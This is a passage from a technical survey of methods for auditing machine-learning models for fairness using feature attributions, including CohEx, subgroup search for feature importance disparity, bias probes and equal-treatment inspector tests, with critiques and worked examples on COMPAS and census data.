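The first two criteria pull against each other, because smaller cohorts are easier to explain accurately. CohEx balances them by minimising

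$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in X_j}\lVert\omega(X_j,x)-e_j\rVert^2+\lambda\sqrt{\max\left(\frac{k-k^*}{|X|},0\right)}$$

where X is the dataset, X_j is cohort j, and e_j is the average attribution in that cohort. The term ω(X_j, x) is the attribution for person x with only the cohort as the reference sample. The second part is a penalty, with strength λ, for using more than the desired number of cohorts, k*.

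The cohorts depend on the attributions, but the attributions depend on the cohorts, so CohEx alternates between the two:

1. Pick k people at random as centres, and assign everyone to the centre with the most similar features.
2. Compute each person's attributions again, using only the members of the same cohort.
3. Average the attributions in each cohort to get its explanation.
4. Add or remove centres to make attributions more alike within cohorts, still assigning each person to the nearest centre.
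5. Return to step 2 until the result stops improving. Then start again with new random centres, and keep the best result from all the attempts.

The cohorts may not settle, so the algorithm stops after a set number of rounds without improvement. The repeated calculations also use a lot of computing resources.

Meng and colleagues tested CohEx on the invented patients described earlier, on a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, and on a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The digit test used 200 images of sevens and nines. The most useful comparison is with a version that computes attributions only once, because it isolates the effect of recalculating them. The table also includes REPID, which the researchers adapted to use the same attributions as the other methods.

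| | Patients (LIME) | Bicycle rentals (SHAP) | Digits (DeepLIFT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality error, CohEx | 0.0052 | 0.503 | 0.0010 |
| Locality error, without recalculation | 0.0157 | 3.189 | 0.0127 |
| Locality error, REPID | 0.0301 | 2.528 | 0.0531 |
| Change after adding a case, CohEx | 0.0027 | 0.102 | 0.0210 |
| Change after adding a case, without recalculation | 0.0167 | 2.595 | 0.0956 |
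| Agreement between runs, CohEx | 41% | 44% | 33% |
| Agreement between runs, REPID | 47% | 100% | 100% |

Recalculation reduced the locality error to about a third of its previous level for the patients, a sixth for the bicycles and a thirteenth for the digits. The patient result is the least certain, because CohEx's error varied between runs by more than its average size. The gain over other methods also depends on the attribution method. When the researchers explained the bicycle model with LIME, CohEx's locality error was 0.155 and VINE's was 0.171, a small difference compared with the variation between runs.

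In the patient example, LIME gave age more weight than family history for almost every patient when it used the whole dataset, so grouping those attributions could not produce a cohort where family history came first. CohEx found such a cohort by recalculating the attributions. In that cohort, family history is the main feature that separates the patients whom the model predicts to be ill from the others.

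CohEx's main weakness is that its cohorts change from run to run. The agreement figures are adjusted Rand indices, which measure how closely two groupings match. A score of 100% means the groupings are identical, and 0% means they agree no more than chance would produce. At 41%, a patient could easily share a cohort with quite different people in the next run. None of the methods did well on the patients with LIME, but with SHAP, VINE and REPID both reached 100% while CohEx stayed at 39%. This would be a serious problem in an audit, because a claim that a model is unfair to a particular cohort should not depend on the random starting points.

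None of the three experiments tests fairness. The bicycle data describe hours and the digit data describe images, not people. The patient data include age, but the study does not compare the model's errors between age groups. CohEx could also hide the influence of a protected attribute. If it produced a cohort consisting almost entirely of women, recalculating the attributions within that cohort would reduce the importance of sex to nearly zero. An auditor can avoid unstable groups and still benefit from recalculation by applying step 2 to demographic groups chosen in advance.

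### Cohorts that people can describe

CohEx also defines a cohort by its central member, which makes it hard to tell who else belongs when there are many features. *Interpreting Inflammation Prediction Model via Tag-based Cohort Explanation* (Meng, Larke and colleagues, 2024) describes cohorts with tags such as "female" or "has smoked". Its method, TagHort, first maximises the number of tags that all members of each cohort share. Among the groupings that achieve this, it chooses the one with the most similar attributions. TagHort computes the attributions only once, so it does not address leakage.

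The researchers applied TagHort to a model that predicts high or low inflammation from diet, health and demographic data with 76.4% accuracy. To stop body mass index from dominating the result, they grouped people only by the attributions for 17 food features, which produced four cohorts. In the two cohorts of smokers, fruit and vegetables such as tomatoes and carrots did less to lower predicted inflammation than they did on average. The researchers consider this plausible because smokers need more vitamin C. Alcoholic drinks raised predicted inflammation most in a cohort of women who had never smoked. The researchers suggest that either an unmeasured cause or a bias in the model could explain this.

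REPID's groups predicted the attributions of new people more accurately, but they were harder to use. At its most accurate setting, REPID produced 16 groups, more than half of which contained fewer than 40 people. TagHort's descriptions were simpler but less exact. Its alcohol cohort contained only women who had never smoked, but not all of them. Checking for bias would therefore mean returning to a fixed group, all women who had never smoked, and comparing the model's errors for them with its errors for everyone else. The study did not make this comparison. It suggests that reweighting the training data might help when a cohort's explanation conflicts with medical knowledge, but it did not test this.

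## Searching for subgroups in which a feature counts differently

An auditor who fixes the groups in advance has to guess which ones matter, while methods such as REPID and CohEx can return groups unrelated to protected attributes. Chang and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their algorithm searches the subgroups defined by protected attributes for the one in which a feature's importance differs most from its overall importance.

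### Combinations of attributes

Checking one attribute at a time can miss a disparity because opposite effects cancel out. Suppose a hiring model scores 100 young women, 100 young men, 100 older women and 100 older men. Experience has an average attribution of +0.2 among young women and older men, and −0.2 among young men and older women. The average is then zero for women, men, young people and older people, so separate audits of sex and age would both show no disparity.

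Fairness measures have the same weakness. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) shows that a classifier can satisfy a fairness condition for every group defined by one attribute and still violate it badly for groups defined by a combination of attributes. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common correction methods, including reweighting, often satisfy the condition for single attributes but not for combinations.

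There are too many combinations of attributes to check them all. A subgroup's definition can require, exclude or ignore each yes-or-no attribute, so d attributes give 3^d possible definitions. Eight attributes give 6,561 and sixteen give about 43 million. Some of these subgroups are empty (nobody is both married and divorced, for example), but the number still grows exponentially. Age and other continuous attributes add more possibilities unless the auditor first sorts people into bands.

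Chang and colleagues therefore define a subgroup by a function g of all the protected attributes, which gives each person a degree of membership between 0 and 1. For example, a biracial person could be half a member of each of two racial groups. Their experiments use a simpler version in which each person is either in the subgroup or not. Each protected attribute has a weight, and a person belongs to the subgroup if the weighted sum of their attributes is above zero. This rule can use one attribute or several, and can use age directly.

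### Defining the disparity

Feature importance disparity is an absolute difference, so it does not show whether the feature counts for more or less in the subgroup than overall. Chang and colleagues call an importance measure separable if it is a sum of attributions for individual people, as it can be with SHAP or LIME. Such a sum depends on the size of the group. If a feature had an attribution of +0.1 for each of 1,000 people, the total would be 100 for the whole group and 10 for a subgroup of 100. The disparity would be 90, even though the feature counted equally for everyone.

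The averaged form, AVG-FID, removes this effect. For feature j it is

$$\text{AVG-FID}(j,g)=\left|\frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}g(x_i)\,\phi_j(x_i)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_j(x_i)\right|$$

where n is the number of people, φ_j(x_i) is the attribution of feature j for person i, and |g| is the size of the subgroup (the sum of everyone's membership). The attributions keep their signs.

An average is harder to maximise than a total, because each person's contribution to it depends on how many others are in the subgroup. But if the size is nearly fixed, the subgroup with the largest total also has nearly the largest average. The algorithm therefore looks for the largest total among subgroups within a narrow range of sizes, such as 1% to 5% of the dataset, then repeats the search for other ranges and compares the averages. It runs twice for each feature, once to find the largest total and once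 to find the smallest, because either subgroup's average could be further from the average for the whole dataset.

### The search as a game

A rule based on protected attributes must define each subgroup, so the algorithm can't find the largest total by simply selecting everyone with a positive attribution. Instead, it uses a cost-sensitive classification oracle, which takes the cost of including each person and returns the rule with the lowest total cost. The algorithm sets each person's cost to minus their attribution, so the lowest-cost rule selects the subgroup with the largest total attribution.

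The oracle takes no account of size limits, so the algorithm enforces them through a game between two players. One chooses the subgroup. The other sets a discount, λ_L, and a surcharge, λ_U, which apply to every person included. Each round has three steps:

1. The first player calls the oracle with a cost of −φ_j(x_i) − λ_L + λ_U for each person, and gets back a subgroup.
2. If the subgroup is too small, the second player raises the discount relative to the surcharge. If it is too large, the second player does the reverse.
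3. The algorithm averages each player's choices so far, and stops if neither player could gain more than a small amount, ν, by departing from that average.

For example, a person with an attribution of +0.1 has a cost of −0.1, so including them lowers the total cost. A net penalty of 0.15 raises their cost to +0.05, and the oracle will then leave them out if a rule allows it.

The theorem bounds the number of rounds this takes by a constant times n²B²/ν², where B limits the size of the discount and surcharge. The result is a mixture of the subgroups from all the rounds, from which one is picked at random. On average, its total disparity is within ν of the best possible, and it breaks the size limits by at most (1 + 2ν)/B.

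This guarantee is compatible with another of Chang and colleagues' results, that finding the largest disparity is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can solve every case efficiently. Their hardness proof uses an importance measure that counts the connections between a subgroup and everyone else, which is not a sum over individuals, so the theorem does not cover it. For separable measures, the theorem counts only the calls to the oracle and assumes that the oracle always finds the best rule. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) point out in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* that nearly all work on correcting statistical discrimination against subgroups assumes an oracle for the related auditing problem, although no efficient algorithm for that problem is known. Efficient methods exist for weighted rules if the data follow a normal distribution or one of a broader family with similar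 properties.

In practice, Chang and colleagues replace the oracle with a linear regression that predicts each person's cost from the protected attributes, and include everyone whose predicted cost is below zero. This is fast but can miss the best rule. In the hiring example, the regression would predict the same cost for all four groups, because neither age nor sex has any effect on average, so it would never single out young women, even though a weighted rule can. The researchers also report the best single subgroup of the right size that the search found, not the mixture in the theorem. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the experiments found the largest disparities. An auditor can check a large disparity on new data, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists.

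### What the search found

The experiments used four datasets:

| Dataset | People | Features | Protected features | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 395 | 32 | 6 | Maths grades at a Portuguese school |
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 95 | 8 | Reoffending within two years, or the COMPAS score |
| Bank | 30,488 | 57 | 4 | Whether a person opens an account after a marketing call |
| Folktables | 50,008 | 52 | 16 | Whether a Michigan resident earns over $50,000 |

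Chang and colleagues measured importance with LIME, SHAP and linear regression on every task, and with saliency on one COMPAS task, for 16 combinations in total. Saliency measures how quickly the prediction changes when a feature changes slightly. The regression measure compares a feature's coefficient in a model fitted to the subgroup with that in a model fitted to everyone. This measure is not separable, so they used a general-purpose optimiser that may not find the best answer.

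A search through so many subgroups could easily find a large disparity by chance. To guard against this, the researchers chose subgroups on one part of the data and measured the disparities on the rest, which was half of the Student dataset and 20% of each of the other datasets. The disparities were very similar on both parts for LIME, SHAP and saliency. They were less stable for linear regression, which is unreliable in small subgroups.

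Some of the test groups were tiny, however. When the task was to predict reoffending, the COMPAS subgroup with the largest SHAP disparity contained 4% of defendants, or about 50 of the 1,234 in the test data. The Student subgroup with the largest LIME disparity contained 1% of pupils, or about two in the test half.

The table shows the largest disparities for the tasks with a yes-or-no outcome and omits linear regression. The last four columns give the subgroup's figure minus the figure for everyone, in percentage points.

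| Task and measure | Feature | Average importance, everyone | Average importance, subgroup | Positive predictions | True positive rate | False positive rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, LIME | Age | 0.0009 | −0.14 | −16 | −20 | −7 | +24 |
| COMPAS, SHAP | Age | 0.012 | 0.41 | +37 | +26 | +40 | −12 |
| COMPAS, saliency | Arrest without charge | 0.09 | 0.02 | −24 | −35 | −12 | +37 |
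| Bank, LIME | Number of employees | −0.003 | 0.03 | +11 | +8 | +7 | −15 |
| Bank, SHAP | Euribor interest rate | −0.004 | 0.016 | +11 | +8 | +7 | −17 |
| Folktables, LIME | Age | −0.0007 | −0.11 | −15 | −9 | −7 | +19 |
| Folktables, SHAP | Education | 0.023 | 0.15 | +17 | +20 | +5 | −9 |

Chang and colleagues say that age is 225 times more important in the Folktables subgroup than overall, although their rounded averages give a ratio of about 157. Both figures are misleading because the overall average is so close to zero that any sizeable value looks enormous next to it. That average may be close to zero only because positive and negative attributions cancel out. The absolute difference, about 0.11, is a better guide.

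It can also be hard to tell who is in these subgroups. The paper labels each one with the protected attributes that have the largest weights in its rule, but a large weight can be negative. One subgroup in the Student dataset is labelled "Urban Home", yet the text describes its members as living in a rural area. A rare attribute can have a large weight even if few members of the subgroup have it. An auditor should therefore count how many members belong to a particular race before concluding that a disparity affects it.

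Not all of the fairness measures indicate harm. In the COMPAS subgroup that SHAP found, defendants who do not reoffend are much more likely than average to be wrongly predicted to do so. In the other two COMPAS subgroups, this mistake is less common than average, but the predicted risks are further from the actual rates of reoffending. In Folktables, where a high predicted income is usually favourable, LIME found a subgroup that gets fewer favourable predictions and SHAP found one that gets more. Calibration is worse than average in three of the seven subgroups and better in four.

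Chang and colleagues conclude that subgroups with large importance disparities need greater scrutiny. That is reasonable, but they do not report the same measures for subgroups of similar size with small importance disparities. Small subgroups often differ from the average in some way, so the results cannot show that an importance disparity makes unfairness more likely.

They also tried the reverse, using the algorithm from Kearns and colleagues to find the subgroups whose false positive rates differed most from the average, then measuring the importance disparities there. These disparities were 15% to 45% as large as those the direct search found. The feature with the largest disparity was the same in four of the seven comparisons. The two searches are therefore related, but neither can replace the other.

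Combining attributes helped find larger disparities in about half of the cases. The clearest example is the third row of the table, where having been arrested without charge is about a quarter as important in the subgroup as overall. No subgroup based on a single attribute had a disparity nearly as large. In the other cases, a single attribute gave a similar disparity, or sometimes a slightly larger one because the algorithm stopped once it was within its error tolerance. An auditor should therefore also check single attributes, which takes little time.

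### Prior convictions in the COMPAS data

Chang and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on COMPAS data to predict reoffending within two years. Using SHAP, they found that the number of prior convictions was substantially more important in a subgroup that made up about 9% of the training data. Being male and being Native American or African American had the most influence on membership in this subgroup. The model's accuracy was about 1% lower for the subgroup than for everyone, and its false positive rate was about 1% higher.

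Training a separate model for the subgroup cut the subgroup's false positive rate by 7.5%, raised its accuracy by 7%, and more than halved the disparity in the importance of prior convictions. Removing prior convictions from the original model reduced the fairness disparity moderately but noticeably lowered the model's performance, probably because the number of convictions is a useful predictor.

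The separate model works better for the subgroup, but it does not equalise the error rates. If the figures are percentage points, the subgroup's false positive rate went from about one point above the original overall rate to about 6.5 points below it. This improvement is much larger than the original gap, so it may come more from fitting a new model than from correcting an unfairness. A fair test would be to fit separate models to other subgroups of the same size and see whether they improve as much.

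Neither remedy explains why prior convictions count for more. Chang and colleagues suggest that the police may treat men in this subgroup differently, which could distort the records of both prior convictions and reoffending. If so, a separate model could match the records more closely and still be wrong about who commits crimes. Finding out would require research into how the police and courts produced the data.

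### Signed averages and the bank example

AVG-FID can miss the kind of difference it seems designed to find. In the bank example, income counts three times as much in group A as in group B, and its attributions are 0.25x and 0.15x respectively, where x is +1 for a high income and −1 for a low one. Half of each group has a high income, so the signed average attribution is zero in both groups and overall, and so AVG-FID is zero too.

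With absolute values, the averages are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.20, so the disparity is 0.05 for either group. The search algorithm needs no other change, because absolute attributions still add up person by person and the theorem still applies.

Signed averages can also differ between groups even when the model treats a feature identically in both. In the earlier variation, the bank scores everyone 0.5 + 0.3x, but only a quarter of group B has a high income. The average of x over all applicants is −0.25, so each person's attribution for income is 0.3(x + 0.25). The signed average is +0.075 in group A and −0.075 in group B.

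| | Signed disparity | Absolute disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Income counts more in group A, incomes are alike | 0 | 0.05 |
| Income counts equally, group B has lower incomes | 0.075 | 0.019 |

A signed disparity thus mainly shows that a feature pushes one group's scores up or down, while an absolute disparity is more sensitive to how much the feature counts. Neither measure isolates the model's weights, since even the absolute disparity is not quite zero in the second row. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation between the feature and the protected attributes could explain part of a disparity.

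Their own simulation illustrates the problem. They generated 4,000 people whose outcome was the sum of three features plus noise, and multiplied the weight of one feature, x₂, by 50 for older Hispanic people, who made up about 13% of the total. Before the change, the largest disparity was 0.13. After it, the search found much larger ones, and the subgroup with the largest disparity included 64% of the affected people. But x₂ ranked only third, with a disparity of 1.78, behind being Hispanic (27.13) and age (10.6).

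This probably happened because x₂ averages 100, so the change also raised the affected people's average outcome from about 200 to about 5,100. The model could attribute that increase to ethnicity and age, while positive and negative attributions for x₂ would largely cancel out within the subgroup. The search identified roughly the right people but poorly indicated which feature counted differently for them.

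### Searches that do not use feature importance

Other methods search for subgroups without computing attributions. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) looks for groups in which a model performs differently, and separates systematic bias from variance in its errors. It would detect the finance rule from the student example, which has no importance disparity but is wrong about the entire minority. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) finds the combination of protected attributes whose share of the population differs most between two datasets. An auditor could use it to find groups that the training data underrepresent relative to a census.

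Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, address the problem that an outside auditor may have only limited access to a company's model. In each query, the auditor submits data on one person from each group and receives only the differences between the model's predictions for them. The average of these differences equals the difference between the groups' average predictions, however the auditor matches people up. This gives the demographic parity gap for every pair of groups, and the audit reports the largest gap.

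The auditor starts with a set of candidate functions, called bias probes, that predict the differences. The algorithm draws people at random but queries the model only when the remaining candidates predict different answers, then discards the candidates that were wrong. Direct sampling needs about four times as many queries to halve the error. The probe method needs at most about twice as many, and often fewer, provided the initial set contains the correct function.

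In a test on COMPAS with two groups and a linear model, the error in the estimated gap was 0.00002, compared with 0.00005 for an earlier auditing method. A version for auditing dishonest companies repeats each query with similar people and takes the most common answer. When the simulated company could falsify answers with 40% probability, the error rose only from 0.019 to 0.021.

Probes can also show where a gap occurs, by averaging the differences among people with particular values of a feature. In the bank example, high-income applicants score 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B. With a lending threshold of 0.6, the applicant from group A gets a loan and the one from group B does not, a difference of 1. For two low-income applicants the difference is zero. The probe detects the unequal benefit of a high income, which the signed AVG-FID misses. But it describes differences in decisions, and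 Ajarra and Basu warn against reading it as ordinary feature importance. The method also compares only the groups of one protected attribute, without searching for combinations. An auditor could treat each combination as a separate group, but every query would then need a person from each group.

Limiting the answers to differences is also meant to stop the auditor from copying the model, but it only partially does so for yes-or-no decisions. Any nonzero difference reveals both decisions. For example, a difference of 1 means the first person got a yes and the second a no. A difference of zero shows only that both people got the same decision.

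KM and Jain (2026), in *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA*, search for subgroups without a predictive model or protected attributes. Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises many features with a smaller number of combined ones, and the summary may fit some people worse than others. A group's loss is the extra error from using a summary shared with everyone else instead of its own. The method splits a dataset into two groups to make the difference in their average loss as large as possible. It starts from a rough split and moves one person at a time whenever that widens the difference. It looks for features that distinguish the two groups only after the split is made.

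In a sample of 2,000 university students, the search found one group of 1,258 with an average loss of 0.06 and another of 742 with an average loss of 5.46. Daytime or evening attendance differed most in how much it contributed to each group's summary, followed by course and gender. When KM and Jain changed the summary to reduce the larger loss, the gap between the groups' losses shrank by about 95%, but the better-served group's loss rose from 0.06 to 1.77.

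The groups were not very stable. Over 30 runs, the typical overlap between two splits was 0.55 on the Jaccard index, which divides the number of people in both groups by the number in at least one. The larger groups from two unrelated splits of these sizes would overlap by about 0.46. The method also cannot detect a feature that counts differently in a model's predictions, because it never uses the predictions. It would split the bank's applicants the same way whatever weight the bank gave to income. It is more useful before training, for checking whether a shared summary of the data discards information about some people.

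## Testing whether explanations differ between groups

Comparing average attributions can miss a large difference between groups, as it does for income in the bank example. Mougan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the whole distribution of attributions in each group. By their definition, a model treats two groups equally if these distributions are the same. They test this by training a second model to guess people's group from the explanations of the first model's predictions.

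### Equal treatment

A model with several features gives each person a list of attributions, one per feature. The explanation distribution is the distribution of these lists over a set of people. If S(f, X) is the list for a person with features X under the model f, and Z is the protected attribute, equal treatment requires

$$S(f,X)\perp Z$$

where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". In other words, a person's attributions give no information about which group the person belongs to.

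The condition applies to the whole list because checking one feature at a time can miss a difference between groups. In an example from Mougan and colleagues, X₁ and X₂ are the results of two fair coin tosses (0 or 1), the model is X₁ − X₂, and the group Z is whether the tosses match. Each feature's attribution is +0.5 or −0.5 equally often in both groups. But the two attributions have opposite signs when the tosses match and the same sign when they don't, so the group can be identified exactly from the two together.

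Equal treatment implies demographic parity. By the efficiency axiom, a person's attributions add up to the difference between their prediction and the average prediction:

$$f(X)=E[f(X)]+\sum_j S_j(f,X)$$

The average is the same for everyone, so the attributions determine the prediction. If the lists of attributions have the same distribution in every group, anything calculated from them does too, including the prediction. A model that violates parity therefore also violates equal treatment. This argument requires a single reference sample for everyone, because the averages could differ if each group were its own reference sample.

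Two groups can have the same distribution of predictions but different explanations, because differences between attributions can cancel out in the sum. Mougan and colleagues show this with a model that adds two features, x₁ + x₂. Let U be a random number between −3 and −1, and V a normally distributed number with a mean of 2. In one group x₁ is V and x₂ is U, and in the other x₁ is U and x₂ is V. The prediction is U + V in both groups, so parity holds exactly.

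However, the explanations differ greatly between the groups. If the groups are equally large and everyone is in the reference sample, each feature averages zero, so its attribution equals its value. On average, x₁ raises the prediction by 2 in one group and lowers it by 2 in the other, while x₂ does the reverse. Mougan and colleagues instead subtract each group's own average, which removes this difference in averages. Equal treatment still does not hold, because the attributions for x₁ then have a bell-shaped distribution in one group and a flat one in the other.

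### Training a classifier to guess the group

The test divides the data into three parts:

1. Train the model on one part, unless it already exists.
2. Compute attributions for the people in another part, and train a classifier, called the inspector, to predict their group from those attributions.
3. Compute attributions for the remaining people, and measure how well the inspector distinguishes the groups among them.

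The last step needs new people because an inspector could simply memorise the ones it was trained on. The measure of success is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Suppose the inspector gives a higher score to people it considers more likely to belong to group 1. If s₁ and s₀ are the scores of randomly chosen members of groups 1 and 0, then

$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(s_1>s_0)+\tfrac12P(s_1=s_0)$$

An AUC of 0.5 means the inspector does no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means it ranks every member of group 1 above every member of group 0. Under equal treatment, the attributions contain no information about the group, so any inspector's true AUC is 0.5. The auditor rejects equal treatment if the measured AUC is significantly above 0.5. Mougan and colleagues use the Brunner–Munzel test for this because it does not assume that the inspector's scores have distributions of the same shape in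 both groups.

AUC is preferable to accuracy because accuracy depends on the sizes of the groups. If 80% of people belong to one group, always guessing that group gives 80% accuracy. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) used simulated data to compare the Brunner–Munzel version of this test with one based on accuracy and another based on AUC. The Brunner–Munzel version was the most likely to detect a real difference, and its advantage was greater when one group made up only 20% of the data.

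An AUC of 0.5 does not prove equal treatment, because a different inspector might be able to distinguish the groups. When Mougan and colleagues explained a model built with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, the AUC was 0.634 with a single decision tree as the inspector and 0.821 with logistic regression. They recommend using the inspector with the highest AUC. An auditor who tries several should choose one using separate data, because the highest AUC on the final data may be partly due to luck.

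### Finding the responsible features

The inspector is itself a model, so an auditor can examine which attributions it relies on. Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model of three independent features, of which only X₃ is related to the protected attribute. If β_j is the model's weight for feature j, a linear inspector's coefficient for that feature's attribution is approximately

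$$\psi_j\approx\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X_j,Z)}{\beta_j\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)}$$

This is zero for X₁ and X₂ but not for X₃, so the inspector correctly identifies the feature whose attributions differ between the groups. The model's own weights could not identify that feature, because all three features may affect its predictions.

Mougan and colleagues say that the inspector's coefficients also show how much each feature contributes to the difference. This interpretation calls for caution because the formula divides by the model's weight. Halving the weight of X₃ halves its effect on predictions but doubles the inspector's coefficient, since the inspector must scale up smaller attributions to produce the same output. A feature that barely affects anyone's score can therefore have a large coefficient.

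### Simulated data and US census data

A useful test should ignore group differences in features the model does not use. To check this, Mougan and colleagues simulated 10,000 people with three features and gradually increased the correlation between X₃ and the protected attribute. The inspector's AUC rose with the correlation when the outcome depended on all three features, but stayed near 0.5 when it depended only on X₁ and X₂. An inspector trained on the features themselves raised a false alarm in the second case, because it detected the difference in X₃, which the model did not use. An inspector trained on the predictions raised no false alarm but was less sensitive when X₃ did affect the outcome.

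They then applied the test to Folktables census data from California. They trained XGBoost models for four prediction tasks and used logistic regression to compare each pair of racial groups. For income, the AUC ranged from about 0.60 to 0.80, and every pair differed significantly. Randomly assigned groups gave an AUC of 0.501. The table compares some of the results with those of an inspector that received only the predictions.

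| Prediction | Groups | AUC from attributions | AUC from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | Asian and other | 0.794 | 0.709 |
| Income over $50,000 | White and Black | 0.613 | 0.570 |
| Income over $50,000 | Black and mixed | 0.603 | 0.523 |
| In employment | Black and other | 0.744 | 0.524 |
| Commute over 20 minutes | Asian and Black | 0.677 | 0.502 |
| Same address a year ago | Asian and mixed | 0.753 | 0.511 |

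In the last three rows, the predictions barely distinguish the groups but the attributions do so fairly well. A low AUC from predictions does not establish parity, because logistic regression on a single number can miss a difference in spread. But in these three cases, a direct measure of the distance between the groups' predictions was also small (below 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the groups did have similar outcomes with different explanations.

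To find the features responsible in the income task, Mougan and colleagues compared the inspector's coefficients with those it learned for randomly assigned groups. Education stood out as what they call a "highly discriminatory proxy", while weekly working hours mattered less. But when they used a linear model to compare white people with those recorded as "other", the inspector's coefficient for education was only −0.007, against 0.579 for class of worker and 0.348 for marital status. The two analyses use different models and measure a feature's role differently, so the finding about education may not be robust. Education is also a plausible reason for a higher income, and the test cannot show whether using it is discriminatory.

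The choice of attribution method made less difference. With linear models, interventional and observational Shapley values gave almost identical AUCs on all four tasks. LIME and SHAP gave similar results on the simulated data, although LIME was slower and less stable.

### The test applied to the bank

The bank example shows how much the result depends on the inspector and on which attributions it receives. The table gives the best AUC each inspector could achieve for three versions of the bank's model, with all applicants as the reference sample.

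| | Linear, income only | Nonlinear, income only | Nonlinear, income and group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's model (level and slope shift) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Level shift only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One rule for everyone, lower incomes in group B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 |

In the bank's own model, group A's income attributions are +0.25 and −0.25, and group B's are +0.15 and −0.15, which lie between them. A linear inspector's score can only rise or fall steadily with the attribution, so a random member of group A outranks a random member of group B exactly half the time. The AUC is therefore 0.5, and the test detects no difference between the groups. A nonlinear inspector can separate the groups perfectly by learning that any attribution further than 0.2 from zero belongs to group A. Logistic regression could do the same if the auditor added the absolute value of each attribution as an extra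 input.

The second row shows the effect of leaving out the protected attribute's own attribution, as Mougan and colleagues do. With only a level shift, income has attributions of ±0.2 in both groups, so no inspector can use them to distinguish the groups. Yet group A's average score is 0.1 higher, which violates parity. The proof that equal treatment implies parity relies on the sum of all the attributions, and here the omitted attribution accounts for the whole difference. The omission is harmless if the model does not use the protected attribute, which is the case Mougan and colleagues consider. If the model does use it, the auditor should include its attribution or check parity separately.

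In the third row, as in the earlier variation, only a quarter of group B has a high income. The model fails the test even though it applies the same rule to everyone. A linear inspector given only the income attributions would therefore flag this bank but not the one that counts income three times as much in group A.

The AUC also doesn't measure how large a difference is. If the income attributions were ±0.201 in one group and ±0.199 in the other, a nonlinear inspector would achieve an AUC of 1. An auditor should therefore report the attributions alongside the test.

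### Judging treatment or outcomes

The philosophical case for equal treatment comes from a strand of liberalism that Mougan and colleagues associate with Milton Friedman and Robert Nozick. In this view, a fair process treats individuals without regard to characteristics such as race, and its fairness does not depend on the outcomes. They illustrate this with blind peer review of papers from Germany and the United Kingdom. Demographic parity would require equal acceptance rates for both countries, even if one submitted better papers. Equal opportunity would require equal acceptance rates among the good papers. Blind review instead aims to judge every paper on its quality, regardless of country.

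Equal treatment is also easier to test in practice than equal opportunity, because it needs only the model, the features and the protected attribute. Equal opportunity requires knowing who deserved a favourable decision, but a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Mougan Navarro sets five requirements for a fairness measure: it should detect discrimination against groups, work without recorded outcomes, need no causal knowledge, detect proxies and explain its findings. He concludes that equal treatment meets all five, while feature importance disparity fails to detect proxies because it compares only averages.

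However, the formal criterion does not match this philosophy. Equal treatment implies parity, so the main objection to parity also applies to it. If German papers were better on average, a reviewer who judged only quality would accept more of them and violate both criteria. In a linear model with independent features, the attributions are just rescaled features, so the model can pass only if every feature it uses has the same distribution in both groups. A model that gave everyone's income the same weight would fail if the groups' incomes differed. Even in the example where two features swap roles, the model adds the same two features for everyone, and only the groups' circumstances differ.

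Mougan Navarro offers a possible defence. He considers it fair to hire someone for better grades but unfair if the grades depend on ethnicity, so a model must be blind to proxies as well as to the protected attribute. On that view, a model that relies on unequally distributed grades or incomes should fail the test. But this demands much more than applying one rule to everyone, and many people who accept the liberal argument would reject it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, which renames the measure "Explanation Disparity" but keeps the same test, treats an inspector that performs better than chance as proof that a model treats groups differently. The bank with a single rule is a counterexample, unless "treatment" includes the effects of people's circumstances.

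### Comparing people in similar circumstances

One response to the objection is to compare explanations only between people who are alike in relevant ways. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* proposes a definition of this kind. If R stands for the features relevant to the task, then for any two groups a and b and any value r,

$$P\bigl(S(f,X)\mid R=r,\ Z=a\bigr)=P\bigl(S(f,X)\mid R=r,\ Z=b\bigr)$$

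If income is the relevant feature, the bank with a single rule now passes, because applicants with equal incomes have equal attributions. The bank's original model fails, since a high income contributes 0.25 in group A and 0.15 in group B.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, test whether a model's explanations differ between groups. They pick 50 people at random from each group and pair each one with the most similar person in the other group. They compare the two sets of SHAP attributions and calculate a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large if group had no effect. A model fails if the p-value is 0.05 or less.

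A neural network trained on the COMPAS data passed the test, with an average p-value of 0.619, even though the rates at which it predicted reoffending for African-American and other defendants differed by 23.9 percentage points. This suggests that the gap came mainly from differences in the defendants' recorded features, such as their criminal histories, rather than from a separate effect of race. However, the high p-value is only limited evidence for this, because it means only that the test found no clear difference among 100 pairs.

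The test also depends on finding good matches. On a German credit dataset with only 200 people available for matching, the test gave an average p-value of 0.525 for a model designed to be fair, compared with more than 0.94 on the other eight datasets. Matching from all 1,000 people raised the average to 0.708. Wang and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 people to match from.

A more basic drawback of matching on every feature is that it can hide proxies. Suppose a lender penalises postcodes where most residents belong to a minority. If each minority applicant is paired with a majority applicant from the same postcode, both receive the same penalty and the lender passes the test. The definition above avoids this by leaving proxies out of R, so applicants with the same income but different postcodes count as alike. The auditor must then decide which features are relevant and which are proxies.

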